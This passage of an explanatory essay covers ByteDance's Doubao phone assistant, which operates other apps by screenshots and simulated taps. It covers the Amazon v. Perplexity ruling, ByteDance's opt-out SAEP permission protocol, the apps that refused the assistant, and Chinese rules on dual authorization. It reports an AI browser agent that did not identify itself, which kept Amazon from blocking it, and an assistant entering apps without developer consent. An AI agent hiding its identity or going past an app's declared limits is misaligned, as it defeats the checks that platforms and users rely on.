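ByteDance has commercial motives too. It owns Douyin, a video app that also sells goods, and the consumer version of the assistant includes its own shopping service. When a user asks the assistant for a weekend hotel in Shanghai, ByteDance learns the destination and budget before any travel site does. It could send the booking wherever it earned most, and Canti raises the possibility that merchants will one day pay to be recommended by an agent, as they now pay for search advertising. Users would then get recommendations that are harder to inspect than the visible advertisements they replaced.

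The phone makers that refused ByteDance deep access have no shopping or messaging business on the scale of Alibaba's or Tencent's to protect, but they are not neutral either. Oppo told Caixin that it preferred to develop its own way for an AI to operate a phone, though it remained open to other companies' language models.

The charge that these risks were a pretext for blocking the assistant is therefore probably half right for Tencent and Alibaba, which faced real risks but also had money at stake. It is much weaker for the banks, which earn comparatively little from advertising and could lose money directly from an agent's mistake.

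### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American court has considered a similar assistant. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in. As Judge Milan Smith describes it in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The Doubao phone uses a similar loop.

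Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and bar them from customers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026). Perplexity's Comet browser did not send the text string that would have identified it as an agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity answered, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that Amazon's real concern was advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it.

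On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Her reasoning in effect required dual authorization, from both the user and Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, soon put the order on hold and vacated it on 4 August.

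The CFAA punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. Smith, writing for a three-judge panel, concluded that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, because only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. The assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer had accessed the servers with its help. The panel therefore did not decide whose authorization counts. Amazon relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that caused messages to be sent on Facebook with its users' consent. But the court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers.

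Smith also reasoned that the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts read its ambiguities in the defendant's favor, and that Amazon's theory could have made ordinary customers criminals for using the assistant. The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak as well. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not pick the best price or product, and only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet.

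The ruling supports the idea that an agent's acts are its user's acts, but it does not give users a right to bring agents onto a platform. Smith limited it to "access" under the two hacking laws and to the facts before the panel, and left open whether the result would differ if a company exercised more control over its agent. Under a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asked whether Amazon might now pursue the users themselves.

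Amazon soon relied on its terms against Meta as well. *Meta和豆包手机，都在解决一个世界性难题* (刘, 2026) reports that on 20 September, 13 days after Meta launched its Muse assistant, Amazon began showing Muse users a notice that an unauthorized agent was breaching the terms they had accepted. Shopify, another e-commerce company, instead agreed to let Muse complete purchases in eligible shops.

Speakers at Fudan and the essay from 第一财经 both cite the Ninth Circuit to support user authorization, though the essay treats foreign cases only as a sign of where the law may be heading. By the court's reasoning, an M153 owner would be the one who accessed Taobao, because the Taobao app on the phone contacts Alibaba's servers and ByteDance's cloud does not. A Chinese court hearing a claim under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law would instead decide whether ByteDance had competed unfairly, and could rule against the company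 even after accepting that the user was the one who accessed Taobao.

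## Who must give permission under the protocol and rules of 2026

In September 2026, ByteDance gave app developers a veto over the Doubao phone assistant's use of their apps, although its defenders had argued that developers have no say over a user's assistant. Under ByteDance's Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a developer's refusal overrides the phone owner's wishes. Whether the law requires the developer's consent is still disputed. ByteDance chose an opt-out rule, so the assistant may operate an app until its developer objects. Many developers will probably never respond, and an opt-in rule would keep the assistant out of their apps until they agreed.

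### The second phone and the 30-day notice period

ByteDance released the consumer version of the assistant on 14 September. Two days later, ZTE's Nubia brand began selling the NaviX Ultra, the first phone designed for it. The phone starts at 5,999 yuan, 2,500 yuan more than the M153. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus in China's smartphone* (Ma, 2026) reports that ByteDance emphasized stability this time and let the assistant operate other apps only as a beta feature. In ByteDance's example, the owner asks for a car to the office, and the assistant confirms the address, selects a type of car and places the order.

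ByteDance published SAEP with the new version and gave developers 30 days' notice. Until 14 October, ByteDance followed an opt-in rule, under which the assistant would operate only the phone's system apps, ByteDance's own apps, and other apps whose developers had agreed through SAEP or by email, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026).

The pause also affected people who had bought the first phone, because ByteDance sent them the new version too. 闫 reports that after 14 September some M153 owners found that the assistant could no longer hail rides or order takeaway for them. This time ByteDance, rather than the apps, had disabled these functions. Several owners complained that they had lost the habit of doing these things by hand.

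闫 also writes that 90 percent of heavily used apps had gradually come to "support" the assistant since its first launch. For most of them, this probably means only that their developers had not blocked it. If the developers had formally agreed, the assistant could have kept operating their apps during the notice period, and 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* reports that few outside apps had agreed.

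### How SAEP decides whether a tap may go ahead

Developers can set permissions for a whole app, a page or a type of action, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant*. They can forbid everything, or only screenshots or simulated input. 证券时报's *豆包AI助手推出SAEP协议* adds that they can single out editing, final posting, deletion and the collection of rewards, such as daily check-ins and prize draws. Developers can build the declaration into the app or answer ByteDance's email, and ByteDance treats both the same way.

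Suppose a restaurant review app lets the assistant search but not post. Its user asks the assistant to find a good noodle shop near the office and to publish a review of yesterday's lunch. The assistant opens the app and requests a tap on the search box. A policy module on the phone then combines four inputs, which 闫 takes from the protocol's front page:

- the identity of the agent
- the system's own security baseline
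- the limits that the app has declared
- the permission that the user has given

The search satisfies all four, so the phone carries out the tap. The assistant reads the results, opens the review page and enters the text. It then requests a tap on "publish". The agent is the same and the user has asked it to post the review, but the app doesn't let agents publish posts, so the module blocks the tap and the user has to press the button herself.

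ByteDance intends the refusal to hold even if the assistant's model ignores it. Under the protocol, the phone enforces limits at the entry points to key system capabilities rather than relying only on the agent to follow them. On the NaviX Ultra, those entry points are presumably the functions that capture the screen and inject touches. For each request, the system also logs the agent, time, app, screen, intended action, applicable policy and outcome. In the example, the log would contain a permitted search and a refused post. 闫 doesn't say whether a bank or an app's developer could inspect the log.

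Limits on an app or page are easier to enforce than limits on an action. The phone can identify the app it is displaying, but a simulated tap gives it little more than a position on the screen, whether the button there reads "save draft" or "publish". To tell the two apart, the phone has to interpret the screen or rely on the assistant's description of its next action.

ByteDance concedes part of this problem in its text. 杨子山 (2026), in *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口*, quotes a passage saying that full system enforcement of limits on an agent's intent depends on the "target version". Sui Gang, director of the cybersecurity organization 404 Lab, concludes that the declarations may have little force and considers SAEP a repair after a crisis, not a security design. As a precaution, a review app could forbid the assistant from using the whole page where users write reviews, but then the assistant could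 not even draft one.

### What happens to an app that does not answer

When the notice period ended on 14 October, ByteDance said it would begin letting the assistant into apps that had not refused. 杨亮 (2026) reports in *155款APP拒绝豆包助手AI自动化操作，腾讯、阿里、美团、快手在列* that it will do this in stages according to risk, so the assistant did not necessarily gain access to all of them that day. Developers can still refuse at any time, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

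People in the industry compare SAEP to the robots protocol, which websites use to list the pages search engines should not crawl. Both have the same default, since search engines generally treat a site without such instructions as open. But a search engine mostly reads public pages, while the Doubao assistant acts inside a customer's account, where it can place orders or delete things.

Xiaomi, a phone maker with its own assistant, relies mainly on developers opting in. It offers them a software kit and supports the Model Context Protocol. An app's developer has to build a function before Xiaomi's assistant can call it. Apple's App Intents and Google's AppFunctions also require developers to act first. According to 杨子山, Google has moved further from ByteDance's approach by prohibiting, in its app store rules since January 2026, AI that reads the screen and presses buttons for the user. A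 store rule would not by itself stop an assistant that a phone maker builds into the operating system.

Under opt-in, an assistant might end up operating only the largest apps, because small developers may not want to pay for the extra work. Someone who books badminton courts through a rarely updated app might never be able to delegate the task, even though nobody objects. Opt-out would cover that app at once, but it puts the burden of responding on thousands of developers who did not ask for the assistant, which 杨子山 calls an unequal relationship.

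Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, praised SAEP for treating developers as partners but objected to its default. He asked whether the emailed notice would reach small and medium-sized developers, and who would compensate for losses between the assistant's first use of an app and the developer's refusal. He wanted ByteDance to keep asking permission before its assistant enters an app. SAEP currently makes no distinction between a developer who never saw the notice and one who read it and had no objection.

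杨子山 expects the industry to divide apps by risk, with opt-in for finance, payments and medicine and a limited opt-out elsewhere. That division seems reasonable, since a wrong search does little harm and a developer can block the next one. ByteDance soon went further for finance. On 22 October, 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) reported that ByteDance now restricts the assistant in banking, trust, payment, credit and other financial apps itself, where it had previously relied on their developers for permission, so the assistant can no longer operate a bank's app just because the bank hasn't objected.

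### The apps that refused

ByteDance published a list of the refusals on 14 October and said it would update it every Wednesday. The first version contained 151 apps, as 李 (2026) reported that morning in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. It included 65 apps linked to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to the video company Kuaishou and 11 to Meituan. The others included Pinduoduo, several banks, China's three big telecom operators, the home-camera brand Ezviz, and the AI chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi. Owners can still install all of these apps and use them by hand.

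Other outlets counted more apps. 东方财富网's *153款App拒绝豆包手机助手操作，阿里腾讯系占比过半* (2026) gave 153 in the early afternoon, and 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) gave 155 late that night, 66 of them from Tencent. The list probably grew during the day. None of the totals is exact, because ByteDance described the Tencent and Alibaba groups as "including but not limited to" the apps named, according to 罗亦丹's *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名* (2026).

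The mix of apps suggests that both competition and caution are motives. Kuaishou competes with ByteDance's Douyin, and DeepSeek and Kimi compete with the Doubao chatbot. 吕 interprets the chatbots' refusals as partly about competition and control, since an outside assistant could use their screens to finish its own tasks. Guo Tianxiang, an analyst at the research firm IDC, had said in September that every participant wanted to keep the initiative. Competition is a weaker explanation for the banks or for Ezviz, whose app can show the inside of people's homes.

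SAEP lets an app forbid individual actions, so if Taobao had worried only about payments, it could have blocked those and still let the assistant search for products. Instead, it refused the assistant altogether. It may have wanted to keep shoppers looking at its own pages, or it may have distrusted limits on individual actions, which ByteDance admits some versions of the system may not fully enforce.

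The list gives no reasons, so readers cannot use it to tell these motives apart. It also makes the opponents look more numerous than they were, because four corporate groups accounted for 113 of the first 151 apps, and each group may have made one decision for all its products. The list also does not show how developers who stayed silent feel about the assistant.

By 22 October, the list had grown to 166. 凤凰网科技 counted 22 new names, including Didi, Air China, the recruitment site Zhaopin and the robot-vacuum maker Roborock. The total rose by only 15 because ByteDance had merged the financial apps into a single category. Some of the 22 had been listed before; Didi, for example, was in the afternoon count of 14 October. Didi's refusal is awkward for ByteDance, which had advertised the assistant with a request for a car.

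A refusal under SAEP stops the assistant, but the protocol doesn't prevent an app from acting against the phone. NaviX Ultra owners reported the *Honor of Kings* warnings and logouts on the evening of 24 September, during the notice period. The next day, ByteDance said the assistant had not performed any operation on Tencent's game systems. It had no clear answer from Tencent and advised owners not to keep trying to log in.

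The cause is unconfirmed. If ByteDance's account is correct, the game reacted to what the phone could do, or to something unrelated to the assistant. Either way, players who had not asked for any automation could not play by hand, and no declaration under SAEP would have helped them.

### From the December guideline to the November notice

In December 2025, soon after the first phone's launch, a guideline on interactions between agents on phones and in the cloud (端云协同智能体交互双重授权安全指引) set out dual authorization. Under the guideline, agents should also identify themselves recognizably and work through standardized interfaces. 杨子山 calls the document industry guidance, which makes it voluntary, but doesn't name the body that issued it.

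The guideline answers the first question by requiring the app's consent. It also suggests an answer to the second, that a developer's silence does not count as permission, because the agent has to obtain it. The guideline's preference for standardized interfaces also counts against ByteDance's method, even in apps that agree to it.

On 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a public hearing in what 杨子山 describes as China's first unfair competition case over an AI agent. At the hearing, the court issued an interim order restraining one side's conduct. 杨子山 treats this as judicial recognition of dual authorization and concludes that an agent operating across apps without permission may be competing unfairly.

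That conclusion may be too broad. 杨子山 doesn't identify the parties, describe the agent's conduct or give the court's detailed reasoning. The court may have based its order on the missing permission alone, or the agent may have done something worse, such as evading an app's technical controls. The order is not a final judgment. It binds only the parties, and other Chinese courts do not have to follow it.

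In May, three government departments jointly issued opinions on the use and development of agents. The translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, defines agents as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". This easily covers the Doubao assistant. It is also somewhat at odds with the scholars' claim that an agent is only its user's tool, because it lists decision-making among the agent's own capabilities. But the definition does not allocate legal responsibility, and the opinions are policy guidance for officials and industry, not legislation, so they could not make a developer's silence count as consent.

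The notice that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released on 6 November has more force. It covers phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents, and ties its requirements to the network-access license they need in China. The NaviX Ultra received its license on 1 September, before these requirements existed. According to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), manufacturers must assess the risk of fraud and have the agent's compatibility with the device verified. If a device changes significantly after licensing, they must report the change and have the device tested as required.

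The notice also says that agents should carry a unique identity code based on national standards. If phones share that code with apps, a bank would no longer have to infer from unusual tapping patterns that an assistant is operating the phone.

The wording on consent is softer. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that the notice calls for promoting declarations by app developers on whether they agree to let agents call their apps. This wording doesn't require declarations, and Xinhua mentions no default for developers who make none. ByteDance can present SAEP as the kind of scheme the ministry wants, but its opponents can answer that asking developers whether they agree makes little sense if silence already counts as agreement.

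General contract law favors the opponents. Under Article 140 of China's Civil Code, silence counts as a declaration of intent only if a law says so, the parties have agreed to it, or it matches their established dealings. A notice that ByteDance published by itself meets none of these conditions. But ByteDance can still rely on its defenders' argument that the user's permission is enough. If that is right, the assistant never needed the developer's consent, and SAEP is a concession that ByteDance could design as it liked. If the law does require the app's consent, 30 days of silence probably does not count as consent.

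A mandatory national standard could settle the question. 杨子山 reports that it was in preparation by September and is meant to cover how agents' permissions are managed and their behavior is controlled, but doesn't report whether it will set a default for apps that do not answer.
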